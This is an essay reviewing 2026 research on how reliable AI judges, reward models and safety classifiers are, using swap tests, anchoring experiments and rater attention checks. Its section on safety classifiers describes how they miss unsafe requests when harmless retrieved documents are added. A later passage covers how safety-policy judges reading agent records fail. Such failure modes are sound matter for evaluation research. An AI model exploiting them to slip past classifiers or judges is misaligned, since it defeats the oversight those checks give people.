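In many tests of question answering, the judge sees a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate is correct according to the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the references with wrong ones. For example, when the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, the original reference is Shere Khan and the swapped one is Bing Russell. There is a candidate answer to match each reference, so each question has four pairings of reference and candidate.

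| | Candidate: Shere Khan | Candidate: Bing Russell |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: Shere Khan | Correct | Incorrect |
| Reference: Bing Russell | Incorrect | Correct |

The right verdict depends only on whether the candidate matches the reference, however odd the reference is. A judge's accuracy under one reference is the average of two shares, the matching candidates it accepts and the other candidates it rejects. The *accuracy gap* is

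accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references.

A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero. One that ignores the reference and relies on its own correct knowledge would score 100% with the original references and 0% with the swapped ones.

Lee and colleagues tested 13 judges on four sets of questions. In a *random swap*, the new reference is an answer of the same type from elsewhere in the set, such as another person's name. In a *plausible swap*, it is a wrong answer, written by GPT-5, that could pass for a right one, such as that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. These are the results for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions.

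| Judge | Accuracy, original references | Accuracy, swapped references | Matching candidates accepted after the swap | Other candidates rejected after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

The last two columns show that GPT-4o rejected nearly every candidate after the swap, as if an answer had to match the reference and also be true. This pattern is more regular than guessing, although 49.8% is about what guessing would produce. Qwen-3-4B-think accepted most candidates, as if either condition were enough. Llama-3.3-70B's judgments agreed with the truth more often than with the reference, and GPT-5's nearly always agreed with the reference.

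The accuracy gap alone would not show this difference, which matters when a reference is more recent than a judge's training data. A judge like GPT-4o would then mark up-to-date answers wrong, and one like Qwen-3-4B-think would accept outdated ones.

Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family, but models trained to reason before answering did better than those that were not. On the same questions, Qwen-3-30B's score fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while its reasoning version's score fell from 99.0% to 85.2%. Prompting a model to reason does not have the same effect as training it to. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, its gap grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points.

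Plausible swaps lowered accuracy less than random swaps did. GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell from 99.1% to 77.1%, and GPT-5's from 99.4% to 98.1%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a random reference conflicts more sharply with what the judge learned in training. A random reference may also look like a data error, which could be a reason not to follow it. Plausible swaps therefore better predict how a judge will handle a reference that is merely newer than its training data.

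### Tracing the failure to the judge's own knowledge

To test whether the judges' own knowledge caused the accuracy gap, Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge answered differently from the original reference and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. The gap almost disappeared on the one question set for which they report this test. Judges can therefore follow a swapped reference when it matches their own answer.

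Judges don't always trust their own answers over the reference. In this version of the test, the original reference contradicts the judge's answer, so a judge that always trusted itself would be much less accurate with the original references than with the swapped ones. The two accuracies were nearly the same. Judges may be unsure of their wrong answers, or may recognise the right answer when they see it.

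Other results suggest that the strength of the judge's knowledge matters. Gaps were larger when the swapped reference was a famous person, such as Elizabeth II, than an obscure one. They were smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly. Lee and colleagues also read GPT-4o's reasoning in 50 cases where thinking step by step had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, GPT-4o used outside knowledge to argue against the reference. In the Mowgli case, it noted that the reference was incorrect and then rejected the candidate for repeating it.

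Telling GPT-4o to base its verdict only on the reference reduced the gap on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Worked examples with swapped references left it at 49.2.

### An earlier score that should not matter

Some systems have a judge score a text, send the text back for revision, and ask for a new score. If the old score stays in the prompt, the judge gets back the memory that separate calls had removed. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether this affects the new score. They used 20 texts of moderate to good quality, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight models scored them from 0 to 5 in three arms:

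- no metadata
- a note that the text is a revision
- a revision note with an attempt number and an earlier score

The earlier score was a random number below 4, the score needed for acceptance. It carried no information about the text, which was identical in all three arms. The experiment used 100 calls for each combination of model, text, arm and randomness setting, for a total of 192,000 calls.

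The table compares the full metadata with no metadata for five of the models.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of texts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

Seven of the eight models, all but Llama-3.1-8B, gave reliably lower scores with the metadata. The confidence intervals are wide (−1.14 to −0.25 for Claude) despite the large number of calls because Kapetanovic and colleagues rightly treated the 20 texts, not the calls, as the units of analysis. Scores for code reviews fell by only 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of text.

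The effect is a leak, since the quality of a text doesn't depend on what a judge thought of an earlier version. But the experiment doesn't show that the earlier score alone caused it, because the third arm adds an attempt number as well as a score, and no arm had an irrelevant number in the same place. All the earlier scores were below 4, so the experiment didn't test whether a high one would raise the new score.

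The size of the earlier score affected the new score in one follow-up test but had almost no effect in another. GPT-4.1's average score for a piece of creative writing fell from 5.00 to 4.36 with the metadata, and the result was almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. For a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27. Classic anchoring, in which estimates shift towards a number that was shown earlier, fits the summary result better than the creative writing result.

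Kapetanovic and colleagues used the same summary to test two remedies: telling GPT-4.1 to assess each criterion separately before scoring, and telling it to disregard earlier scores and revision notes.

| Instructions | Average with no metadata | Average with full metadata | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Step-by-step assessment | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
| Warning to disregard metadata | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

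The warning raised the scores with metadata from 3.82 to 4.04, but it also raised the scores without metadata, so the difference between them remained. A team that looked only at the scores with metadata might conclude that the warning had removed half of the bias. Every change of instructions therefore needs its own control arm. The warning did stop the new score from rising and falling with the earlier one, but the presence of metadata still lowered it.

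The warning worked better on data from a system that checks messaging campaigns against rules. People had labelled 441 samples as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older AI classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors with no metadata and 23.0% with a revision note, but only 11.3% when it also saw the old, wrong label. For the other 219 samples, the researchers invented a wrong earlier label. Seeing this label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, and the model switched to it on 17 of the 167 samples it had labelled correctly without metadata. With the warning, its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the wrong label.

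The two results don't show when a warning works, because the test on scores used only one text and one model. When the judge doesn't need the earlier score, leaving it out of the prompt is more reliable than adding a warning.

### One citation, two dates

The date control in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) is a swap item in which changing only the date in the question changes the correct verdict. The judges had to check whether an answer cited an RFC (a numbered internet standards document) that was still in force. RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821 as the specification for sending email in 2008, so an answer citing RFC 2821 is wrong for a question about 2010 but right for one about 2005.

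For each of 48 replacements, Shah and colleagues wrote one answer with this fault and three correct answers. Each correct answer tests for a different shortcut that would let a judge catch the fault without checking whether the document was in force.

| Item | Example | Correct? | Judge that it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | RFC 2821, asked about 2010 | No | One that accepts any relevant citation |
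| Successor | RFC 5321, asked about 2010 | Yes | One that objects to every citation |
| Date control | RFC 2821, asked about 2005 | Yes | One that objects to old documents whatever the date |
| Decoy | RFC 2710, which RFC 9777 updated without replacing | Yes | One that objects whenever a newer document on the subject exists |

Judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without the sentences that mentioned the replacement. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults, about the same rate as the leading models. But it also objected to 43 of the 48 date controls, so it was hardly comparing dates. After two worked examples, it objected to only five of the controls.

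The four judges in the main experiment did much better. GPT-5.5 caught 46 faults and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 43, and neither objected to any date control. GPT-5.5 wrongly called the older document replaced in eight of the 48 decoys, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in six. All of those decoys paired documents with nearly identical titles, so the judges were probably relying partly on resemblance. The decoys can't rule out that resemblance also helped them catch the faults, because an RFC that replaces another usually repeats much of its abstract, while one that only updates another usually doesn't.

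Shah and colleagues counted a fault as caught only if the judge gave the right reason, that a newer document had replaced the cited one. This rule mattered most for correct answers, which cited the newer document. Gemini objected to 22 of these 48 answers but never said the document was out of date, so counting every objection would have given it a false-alarm rate of nearly half. The rule can also show when a judge objects to a faulty answer for the wrong reason. In the pilot, when Gemini saw only the citation, it objected to all 24 faults but gave the right reason for 11.

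### An incomplete record

The judges in this experiment could also receive a line from a record of which documents had been replaced. With a correct record, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple lookup would do the same, so we can learn little about the judges from this result. Shah and colleagues therefore deleted half of the replacements from the record, which then listed 24 outdated documents as in force. The judges still had both documents' abstracts.

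| Faults caught, out of the 24 deleted from the record | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 23 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Record: "in force" | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Record: "no replacement recorded" | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Record labelled as an unverified note | 18 | 24 | 17 | 2 |
| Record with a warning that it is incomplete | 22 | 23 | 17 | 5 |

Every judge caught fewer faults with the record than without it, and did not comment on most of the answers it missed. The drop occurred again with a different random set of deletions. Even when shown the true statement "no replacement recorded", the judges caught considerably fewer faults than they did without a record.

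Trusting an official-looking record is reasonable when nothing suggests that it has gaps. It also reduced GPT-5.5's false alarms from eight to none on the decoys, where the record was right. A warning that the record was incomplete restored nearly all of the catches for three judges, but it also brought back GPT-5.5's eight false alarms. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the abstracts, instead of weighing the two against each other for each document.

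Judges sometimes noticed faults that they didn't report. In an exploratory run, Shah and colleagues let judges report a conflict between the record and the documents. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faults, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. A form without this option may therefore make some judges seem to notice less than they do.

### Edited images and a judge's own noise

In most of these tests, the researchers could keep the target identical, but this is harder with images. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) audited five judges that score how well an AI system has edited a photograph. They used 1,196 edits and 13 cues that should not affect the scores, including a false claim that most evaluators liked the edit, a small sticker, a watermark and a change of brightness.

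A change of brightness could spoil an edit meant to darken the sky. Huang and colleagues checked for such damage by having other AI models compare the images with and without each cue, and people inspected 30 examples of each visual cue. They also tested the AI checkers on images with no change and on images in which they had deliberately undone or blurred the edit. They left one cue, an inset that enlarged part of the picture, out of the overall counts because its results were doubtful.

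Judges don't give the same score every time, so Huang and colleagues also measured how much the scores moved when nothing had changed. This baseline is essential when measuring the average size of a change regardless of direction, because random ups and downs then add up instead of cancelling. On a scale from 1 to 10, Gemini 3.5's ratings for following the instruction moved by 1.85 points on average with the claim about other evaluators and by about 1.75 points with no cue, which is weak evidence of bias. Kimi K2.5's ratings moved by 0.52 points with the claim and 0.27 with no cue, which is better evidence of an effect.

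All five judges rated edits higher on all three criteria when they saw the claimed majority. When the judges chose between two edits, attaching the claim to the edit that people had rejected made every judge agree less with people.

The sticker, which covered at most 4% of the image, changed scores more than any alteration of the whole image. Some of this change may be correct, because one of the three criteria was whether the edit preserved the details of the original photograph, and an unrequested sticker fails to preserve them. The checks established that the sticker left the requested edit intact, which isn't enough for this criterion. The sticker's effect on ratings for following the instruction is clearer evidence of a leak. For Qwen3.5, these ratings moved by 1.13 points, compared with about 0.24 with no cue.

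Huang and colleagues also swapped the order of two edits and changed nothing else. Qwen3.5 reversed its verdict for 60.9% of pairs, compared with 10.5% when it saw the same pair twice in the same order. Gemini 3.5 was the most consistent judge on this test, although its scores for single images were the noisiest. A judge's result on one kind of control item is therefore a poor predictor of its result on another.

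### Prompts and safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a model that classifies requests or responses as dangerous or safe. Whether a response is harmful can depend on the request, so the request should affect the classification. But a classifier that flags every exchange with an alarming request will also block many good refusals.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) measures how well classifiers perform when they see only the prompt. The researchers trained classifiers on complete exchanges, then withheld the responses. For four of the classifiers, more than half of the exchanges they blocked based on the prompt were safe. Almost all of the best classifier's success came from the response.

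A test that leaves out the prompt or the response can't show how a classifier weighs the two when it sees both, but pairing a prompt with a response from a different exchange could. If a team puts a sloe gin recipe under a request for help with a weapon, the exchange is harmless, and a classifier that blocks it is judging the request. Putting a dangerous reply under an innocent question would show whether a harmless prompt can make the classifier miss a harmful response.

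Harmless context can cause classifiers to miss dangerous requests. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested classifiers on requests with and without retrieved documents, which many chatbots look up before they answer. Adding five harmless documents changed about 14% of verdicts on safe requests, mostly from "unsafe" to "safe". This reduced false alarms, but the same tendency led classifiers to miss unsafe requests. The classifiers may associate encyclopedic text with safety, or they may default to "safe" when the input becomes complicated. Testing them with documents of equal length but sinister tone would help separate these explanations.

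### Swapped prompts for reward models

Reward models, which score answers so that other models can learn from them, pose a special problem for swap tests. Developers usually train them on preferences between answers to the same prompt. Suppose the score of answer y under prompt x is

r(x, y) = m(x, y) + c(x),

where m is how good the answer is for that prompt and c is an amount that the prompt adds to every answer. When the model compares two answers to one prompt, c cancels, so training never determines it. When a team moves answer i from its own prompt to prompt j, c doesn't cancel:

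r(xᵢ, yᵢ) − r(xⱼ, yᵢ) = m(xᵢ, yᵢ) − m(xⱼ, yᵢ) + c(xᵢ) − c(xⱼ).

A single swap can therefore produce a large change unrelated to the answer. Permuting the prompts removes this effect from the average because the c terms then sum to zero.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used a set of replacements that would suit other judges too.

| Replace the prompt with | What the comparison measures |
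|---|---|
| Four random prompts | The penalty for an unrelated prompt |
| The four most similar prompts | The penalty for a near miss |
| Random prompts of similar length | Whether length explains the penalty |
| Three rewordings of the prompt | Sensitivity to wording alone |
| One generic instruction, such as "Please respond." | What remains when every answer has the same prompt |

For 94% to 97% of answers, the reward models gave a higher score under the answer's own prompt than under any of four random ones. By chance this would happen 20% of the time. The researchers then kept the prompts but replaced every answer with the same polite sentence, and the original prompt produced the highest score only 19% to 21% of the time. This rules out that the original prompts raised scores regardless of the answer.

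The fixed reply was a more informative test when the wrong prompts asked for something related to the original. Two reward models then scored the original prompt highest 43% and 47% of the time (chance is 25%), even though every prompt had the same one-sentence polite reply. So part of their apparent sensitivity to mismatched answers came from the prompts themselves.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also found that the choice of wrong prompt affected the score about as much as the choice of answer did, so a team should try several wrong prompts for each answer. The team should also format the inputs carefully, because leaving out the end-of-text marker greatly reduced the penalty for a wrong prompt in most of the reward models that use one.

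Some prompts really do have better answers than others, so not all differences between prompts are errors. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted an estimate of each prompt's typical score before selecting the top 30% of answers, they removed this information, and people's helpfulness ratings of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The subtraction also made the selections of two recent AI judges worse, by 0.10 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

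Recognising an unrelated prompt is easy, and reward models do less well when every answer is on topic. *RMGAP* (2026) uses four answers in different styles and a prompt written to suit each one, so which of the same four answers is best depends on the prompt. A terse definition of armed robbery is best for someone who wants the precise legal meaning, and a chatty one is best for a community workshop with teenagers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a widely used type of reward model, averaged 70 out of 100.

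Deleting the prompt can give a different result from swapping it. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), deleting the question generally changed the scores of worked solutions less than deleting parts of the solution did. The researchers conclude that reward models' scores depend more on whether the solution is coherent than on the question. But a worked solution often makes the question fairly obvious, so deleting the question may remove little information, whereas a wrong question would conflict with the solution.

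Other prompt swaps change something that should make no difference. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender of the user or another person, and selected the pairs where this difference was irrelevant to the task. A Skywork reward model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt mentioned someone white or male. A constant bonus would do no harm in training that compares answers to the same prompt, but this bonus was larger for responses that a model had originally written for the prompts mentioning someone white or male. Training with this reward model could therefore lead a model to answer the two groups differently.

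Demir and colleagues use a remedy similar to the matched comparison for gestures. They score the answers written for a man and for a woman under the same prompt, after changing words such as "he" and "she" to fit. If the prompt raises the scores of all answers, it then raises both.

### Why judges fail in opposite directions

GPT-4o did not follow a reference that contradicted what it had learned, while a random number lowered GPT-4.1's scores. Judges may rely on whichever source they have the most confidence in. A model has firmly learned the answers to science questions, so it relies on them over the reference. It is uncertain whether a summary deserves 3.8 or 4.2, so an earlier score has more influence. A judge has to infer from two abstracts whether one RFC replaced another, so it more readily accepts a plain statement that the document is in force.

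The smaller accuracy gaps for obscure names and fast-changing facts fit this explanation, but the explanation remains a guess because the experiments differed in both models and tasks. A direct test would give one judge both kinds of context for the same set of questions, ranging from ones it can answer without context to ones it can't.

Newer models may also be more likely to rely on whatever the prompt supplies. GPT-5 nearly always followed swapped references, which was correct in that test. GPT-5.5 followed the incomplete record for 15 of 24 outdated citations, an understandable error. If the same tendency caused both results, models that improve on one test could get worse at the other.

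The remedies can also conflict. Instructing GPT-4o to rely solely on the supplied reference made it somewhat better at marking answers against that reference. The same instruction would be bad for a judge with an incomplete record, which can catch an outdated citation only by looking beyond that record.

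## What a passed or failed check does not show

A rater who notices very little can still pass a swap test, and a rater can fail one by reasoning sensibly from an odd pairing of prompt and answer. The result may also depend on whether raters recognise the test items, and a group's average may not match how any individual rater performed.

### Raters who never change a rating

The relevance question exposes raters who ignore the prompts. But a rater can read the prompt, mark the gin recipe irrelevant and still tick "no contradiction" out of habit, as they do for every other answer. The lower relevance rating shows that this rater read the context, but not that they would notice a contradiction.

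Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, test for this by editing the target instead of its context. They divide the edits into those that leave the correct verdict the same and those that change it, and calculate a separate measure for each:

S = the share of verdicts that stay the same after an edit that preserves the correct verdict,

R = the share of verdicts that change after an edit that alters the correct verdict.

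S measures invariance, and R measures sensitivity to the property itself, not to the prompt. A perfect judge scores (1, 1). A judge that always gives the same verdict scores (1, 0), and one that changes its verdict after any edit scores (0, 1). Averaging the two numbers would give both useless judges 0.5, so Chen and colleagues always report both numbers.

The judges had to decide whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. "The method may improve performance in this basin" goes too far if "this basin" becomes "all basins", or if "may improve" becomes "substantially improves". Edits that should not affect the verdict changed the layout, clause order or formality. One AI model wrote the edits and a model from a different family checked them. Three people then compared each pair of sentences, without knowing which was the original, and decided whether one claimed more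 than the evidence allowed. This left 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that should not.

The researchers used a cutoff to turn the seven judges' graded scores into verdicts. A cutoff that lets verdicts change more easily raises R, the share of verdicts that change when they should, but lowers S, the share that stay the same after neutral edits. The researchers therefore compared the judges at cutoffs where S was at least 0.90. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, so the judges kept their verdicts after about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed them. Judges that reacted equally to both kinds of edit would have had an R of only 0.055, so these judges did distinguish between them to some extent.

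| Judge | Invariance (S) | Sensitivity (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |

A team that tested only invariance would choose one of the two judges at the bottom of this table, the least sensitive of the seven. The judges were also much less sensitive to some kinds of edit than to others. On average, they changed their verdicts after 44.5% of edits like changing "some" to "all", but after only 21.0% of those that removed a cautious word such as "may".

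The true sensitivity may be somewhat higher than 0.319. If the annotators mistakenly thought an edit mattered when it changed nothing, a judge that rightly kept its verdict was marked wrong. All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better.

R counts any change of verdict, even one in the wrong direction, and such changes can be common. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote two answers to each medical conversation, one to meet a requirement and one to break it, and the researchers inspected the pairs by hand. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, then judged both answers. It passed the good answer and failed the bad one in only 186 of 493 pairs (37.7%). It did the opposite in 88 pairs and gave both answers the same verdict in 219. The verdict therefore changed in more than half of the pairs, but nearly a third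 of those changes were in the wrong direction.

The 37.7% figure is a poor guide to current judges. The judge was a small model from 2024, and the model that wrote the answers was also small and may have produced some that didn't work as intended. The design is still useful because it shows whether verdicts change in the right direction.

Tests that change the standard instead of the target have given mixed results. When Bagaria and colleagues kept the answer and reversed the requirement, the judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, got more encouraging results with five newer judges, which read records of AI agents' actions and decided whether each agent had complied with a safety policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts,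 depending on the judge. Of the 516 changes, 515 were from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should have been. A higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean a better judge, since seriously dangerous behaviour remains unsafe under a lenient policy. But the verdicts clearly depended on the policy, because a judge that ignored it would have changed none of them.

A swap test mainly measures how a judge responds to the text around a target, and a judge that responds to that text may still miss a change within the target. To find out whether raters notice changes in the target, a team has to include some targets in which the property has changed. It could edit the gin recipe to say that the gin needs three months and, two lines later, that it is ready the next morning. The original and edited recipes would each appear in both contexts, and no rater would see more than one version. Suppose a team does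 this for a large sample of answers and gets these invented results.

| Share flagged as self-contradictory | Own context | Swapped context |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 3% | 3% |
| Answers with a planted contradiction | 70% | 45% |

If the check used only the original answers, the raters would pass. The planted contradictions show that the context does affect them, by making them miss faults rather than imagine them. The raters may stop reading carefully once they see that an answer is useless. The original answers can't reveal this effect because their flag rate of 3% is already too low to fall much.

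### Marking an answer down for a good reason

A rater who trusts an irrelevant answer less may be making a sound inference. Suppose that 10% of a company's answers come from a faulty chatbot, which makes factual errors in 30% of its answers and strays off topic in 50%. The rest come from a good chatbot, with figures of 5% and 2%. For simplicity, suppose also that each chatbot makes errors equally often on and off topic. The overall error rate is

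0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 5% = 7.5%.

The share of answers that are off topic is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.068, and the faulty chatbot wrote 0.050 / 0.068 = 73.5% of them. The error rate among off-topic answers is therefore

0.735 × 30% + 0.265 × 5% ≈ 23%.

An off-topic answer is three times as likely as the average answer to contain an error. A rater who has seen many of these answers and can't check a claim would be right to doubt it more when the answer is off-topic.

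People routinely use context this way when they answer surveys. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016), in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, explain that respondents expect a researcher, like anyone in a conversation, to say only what is relevant. They asked people whether they supported a fictitious "Data Sharing Act", right after a question about either Google giving users control of their data or the US government collecting private emails. A respondent who has never heard of the act has little to go on except the earlier question. A rater may likewise assume that a recipe appears under a news article for a reason.

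The inference is wrong for a swap item because the team, not the chatbot, caused the mismatch, so the chance of an error is still 7.5%. The raters can't know this, so a leak in their factual accuracy ratings may be a sensible habit applied where it doesn't work.

The accuracy score is still contaminated. A team collects it for information that the relevance score doesn't provide. In this example, learning that an answer is off topic multiplies the odds of an error by about 3.8, which raises the probability from 7.5% to 23%. If the rater has already made this adjustment, and an analyst who sees the low relevance score makes it again, the estimate rises to 53%. The analyst's adjustment is therefore correct only if the raters haven't already made it.

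The inference also justifies flags only in doubtful cases. Even at 23%, an off-topic answer is more likely than not to be free of errors, so a rater who flags only probable errors shouldn't flag it just for being off topic. But if a claim looks suspicious enough to have a 25% chance of being wrong in an average answer, the same adjustment raises that chance to about 56%, and a flag becomes reasonable.

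Self-contradiction is different because the rater can check it by reading the answer. Suppose that the figures above applied to contradictions, and that a careful reader finds 90% of them. A rater who reads an off-topic answer and finds none should lower the probability from 23% to

(0.23 × 0.10) / (0.23 × 0.10 + 0.77) ≈ 3%.

Raters can hardly justify flagging a response for self-contradiction because of an irrelevant prompt. In Hosking and colleagues' audit, the irrelevant prompt's effect on self-contradiction ratings is therefore harder to justify than its effect on factual-error ratings, although the evidence for it is weaker.

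One remaining defence is that suspicion made the raters read more closely and find real contradictions. If they have to quote the two conflicting statements, a second person who doesn't see the prompt can decide whether the contradiction is real.

A team could also tell its raters that it assigned some prompts at random, so a mismatch is not evidence about the chatbot. If the leak on factual accuracy then disappears, the raters' inferences from the mismatch probably caused it. But the raters would also know they are being tested.

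### Raters who recognise the test

Even without such an announcement, a gin recipe under a news article stands out. Raters who suspect a test may judge that item differently from ordinary ones or change how they work afterward.

In forensic proficiency tests, analysts examine samples with a known correct result. In most of these tests, the analysts know they are being tested, and *Blind testing in firearms* reports research in which they behaved differently than in routine casework. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that analyse a test sample several times and report the average, but analyse ordinary samples only once. There are also anecdotes of laboratories halting other work to recalibrate instruments for a test.

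The usual remedy is a blind test. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) first studied how evidence normally reached each section, so that their test cases would look like real ones (*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). A team planting swap items can similarly use the kinds of mismatch that its chatbots produce.

A conspicuous swap could make the leak between questions look smaller or larger than it is in ordinary work. Raters who recognise the swap may take unusual care to keep the questions separate, which would reduce the leak. Or the absurd pairing may leave a worse impression than any ordinary off-topic answer would, which would exaggerate it.

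Raters can also pass planted items by a method that doesn't work on other items. Naderi and Cutler (2025), in *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, found that some crowdworkers rated test clips correctly but gave inconsistent ratings in the rest of the task. These workers began to fail when the researchers changed the sizes of the video files but not how the videos looked, which suggests that they had been judging the files instead of watching the clips.

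How well an attention check predicts other behaviour seems to depend on what it tests. Lundmark (2025), in *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding*, compared how strongly people who passed and people who failed attention checks responded to the treatments in a large set of survey experiments. Those who passed responded a little more strongly. The difference was largest for questions that tested whether people had noticed the treatment (0.08), smaller for direct instructions to choose a particular answer (0.04), and absent for subtle traps. This is mildly encouraging for swap items, because the relevance question is also about what the team changed.

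Planted checks may also alter the ratings that follow them. In *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (2018), Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez warn that people who have just passed a trap question may be wary, annoyed or distracted. A typical trap question appears to ask which sports the respondent plays, but its instructions contain a hidden request to ignore the list and type "I read the instructions".

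Experiments have found that checks affect how people do on some tasks and not on others. Hauser and Schwarz, in *It’s a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on “Tricky” Tasks*, found that people did better on mathematical puzzles with a tempting wrong answer when the check came before the puzzles than when it came after. People may have learned from the check that a question can be more complicated than it looks.

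The 2016 survey experiments, which included the question about the Data Sharing Act, tested whether the trap that made people more careful with puzzles also made them less open to influence from context in ordinary survey questions. The researchers put the trap either before or after questions whose answers are known to depend on context, such as the order of the options. Context mattered equally in both cases, and the experiments had at least an 82% chance of detecting a change of 0.3 standard deviations. If raters react the same way, planting swap items is unlikely to remove a leak from their ordinary work or to create one.

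Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018), in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?*, also found no effect in two studies with 816 people. In the first, some respondents got a 24-item questionnaire about their conduct at work with two instructions such as "please select number two" in it. They scored an average of 5.64 on a 7-point scale, against 5.54 for respondents who didn't get the instructions. The difference isn't statistically significant, but by a rough calculation the data would also fit a difference of 0.2 points, so a small effect remains possible.

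Checks that give feedback can change people's work considerably. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* describes a task in which people drew boxes around objects in images. Of the standard methods the researchers tried for improving quality, the only one that worked was including visible test items and telling workers how accurate they had been. Swap items normally come without feedback, and a team that wants to measure its raters' usual habits should withhold feedback until the test is over.

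None of these studies used swap items, so a team should measure how its own raters react to them. To check whether swaps affect ordinary ratings, it can give some randomly chosen raters a batch without swaps and compare how the two groups rate the same ordinary answers. To check whether raters learn to spot swaps, it can compare the leak on each rater's first swap with the leak on later ones. If the leak is 12 points on the first swap and 5 points afterwards, raters have probably learned to treat swaps differently from ordinary items, and the first figure is the better guide to how they react when they aren't expecting a test. That figure is less precise, though, because each rater has only one first swap.

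This is also a reason to include near swaps as well as far ones. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* makes the general point that test items should cover a range of difficulty for the results to predict performance outside the test. If the leak is 8 points with an unrelated prompt, 4 points with a prompt on the same topic and close to zero with a prompt about a similar product, the team can estimate the leak for the off-topic answers it actually gets.

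### Averages and contexts that nobody tested

Leaks can cancel out between raters, just as they can between good and poor answers. If half of the raters take 0.4 points off a mismatched answer because it looks bad, and the other half add 0.4 because they skim it and give it their usual high score, the average leak is zero. Recruiting more raters of both kinds narrows the confidence interval around zero, so the group is more likely to pass an equivalence test even though each mismatched answer's score still depends on who rated it.

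An overall accuracy score can hide differences in the kinds of error that judges make. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) edited records of AI agents' behaviour so that 16 broke the rules and 16 complied. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 11 of the violations and 15 of the compliant records correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 14 and 12 correctly. Both were right on 26 of the 32 records, but Claude missed more violations and Gemini wrongly flagged more compliant records. With so few records, these differences could be due to chance.

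An average over different materials can hide a problem too. Weng and colleagues rewrote their safety policy without changing its meaning, then measured the share of verdicts that changed, minus the share that changed when they reran the same prompt. For GPT-5.4-mini, the difference was only 1.1% overall, but it was 3.2% on one of the two collections of records and −2.9% on the other, where rerunning the prompt changed more verdicts than rewriting the policy did.

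The judges in that study also failed on mostly different records. For any two judges, both changed their verdicts on fewer than 20% of the records where at least one did. Removing the items that mislead one judge therefore does little to protect another.

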